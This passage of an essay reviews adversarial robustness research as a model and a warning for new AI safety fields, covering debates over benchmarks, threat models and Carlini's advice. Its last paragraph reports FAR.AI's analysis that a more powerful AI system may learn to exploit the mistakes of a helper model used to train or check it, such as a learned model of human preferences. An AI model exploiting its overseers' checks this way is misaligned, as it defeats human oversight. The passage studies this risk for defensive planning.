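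There are two explanations for the gap between growth and results, and they lead to different advice. Schwinn and colleagues blame poor testing and vague goals. They criticise the pursuit of better numbers but still want community leaderboards and simpler problems, so they agree with the Center for AI Safety that the field should have a shared score and disagree about what should support it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* blames the threat model, arguing that researchers concentrated on making individual models robust when they should have protected whole systems with several layers of defence. If that is right, a shared score did harm by keeping thousands of people working on the wrong problem.

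In reply to the second explanation, Rando and colleagues present the argument that small perturbations were always a simplified problem, hard enough to drive research and necessary to solve for real-world robustness. They recommend that each paper state whether it aims at practical security or scientific understanding, and they think researchers who cannot solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving broader ones. Either way, the number of meetings and papers was a poor guide to how close anyone was to a solution.

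### The case as a model and as a warning

Hendrycks's review of AI safety research lists adversarial robustness as "helpful for safety community building efforts and improving safety culture". It gives the subject the highest rating for importance but the lowest for neglect, because so many people already work on it. It also reports the criticism that most of them study particular changes to images and ignore more important attacks. The review therefore endorses the field as a place to recruit researchers who care about reliability, but endorses its methods only modestly.

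Carlini asked people who wanted to build a new field not to repeat the old one. His main advice was to choose a problem that does not contain the problem of adversarial examples, because he thought anyone who had to solve that first would lose. He acknowledged that text might be easier to defend than images, since a model reads one of about 100,000 possible tokens at a time instead of a million continuous values, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

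FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, applied the warning to particular plans. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) starts from the claim that even the most advanced systems are vulnerable to attack. Many alignment plans use one AI system as a helper to train or check a more powerful one. The more powerful system may learn to exploit the helper's mistakes as an attacker would. The researchers rated five groups of plans by how easily the more powerful system could do this and how much it would gain. Their ratings, which they call subjective, put two groups at high risk, including training a system on a learned model of human preferences, and none at zero risk. They use the field's history as a reason to plan around weak robustness, rather than as a timetable to copy.
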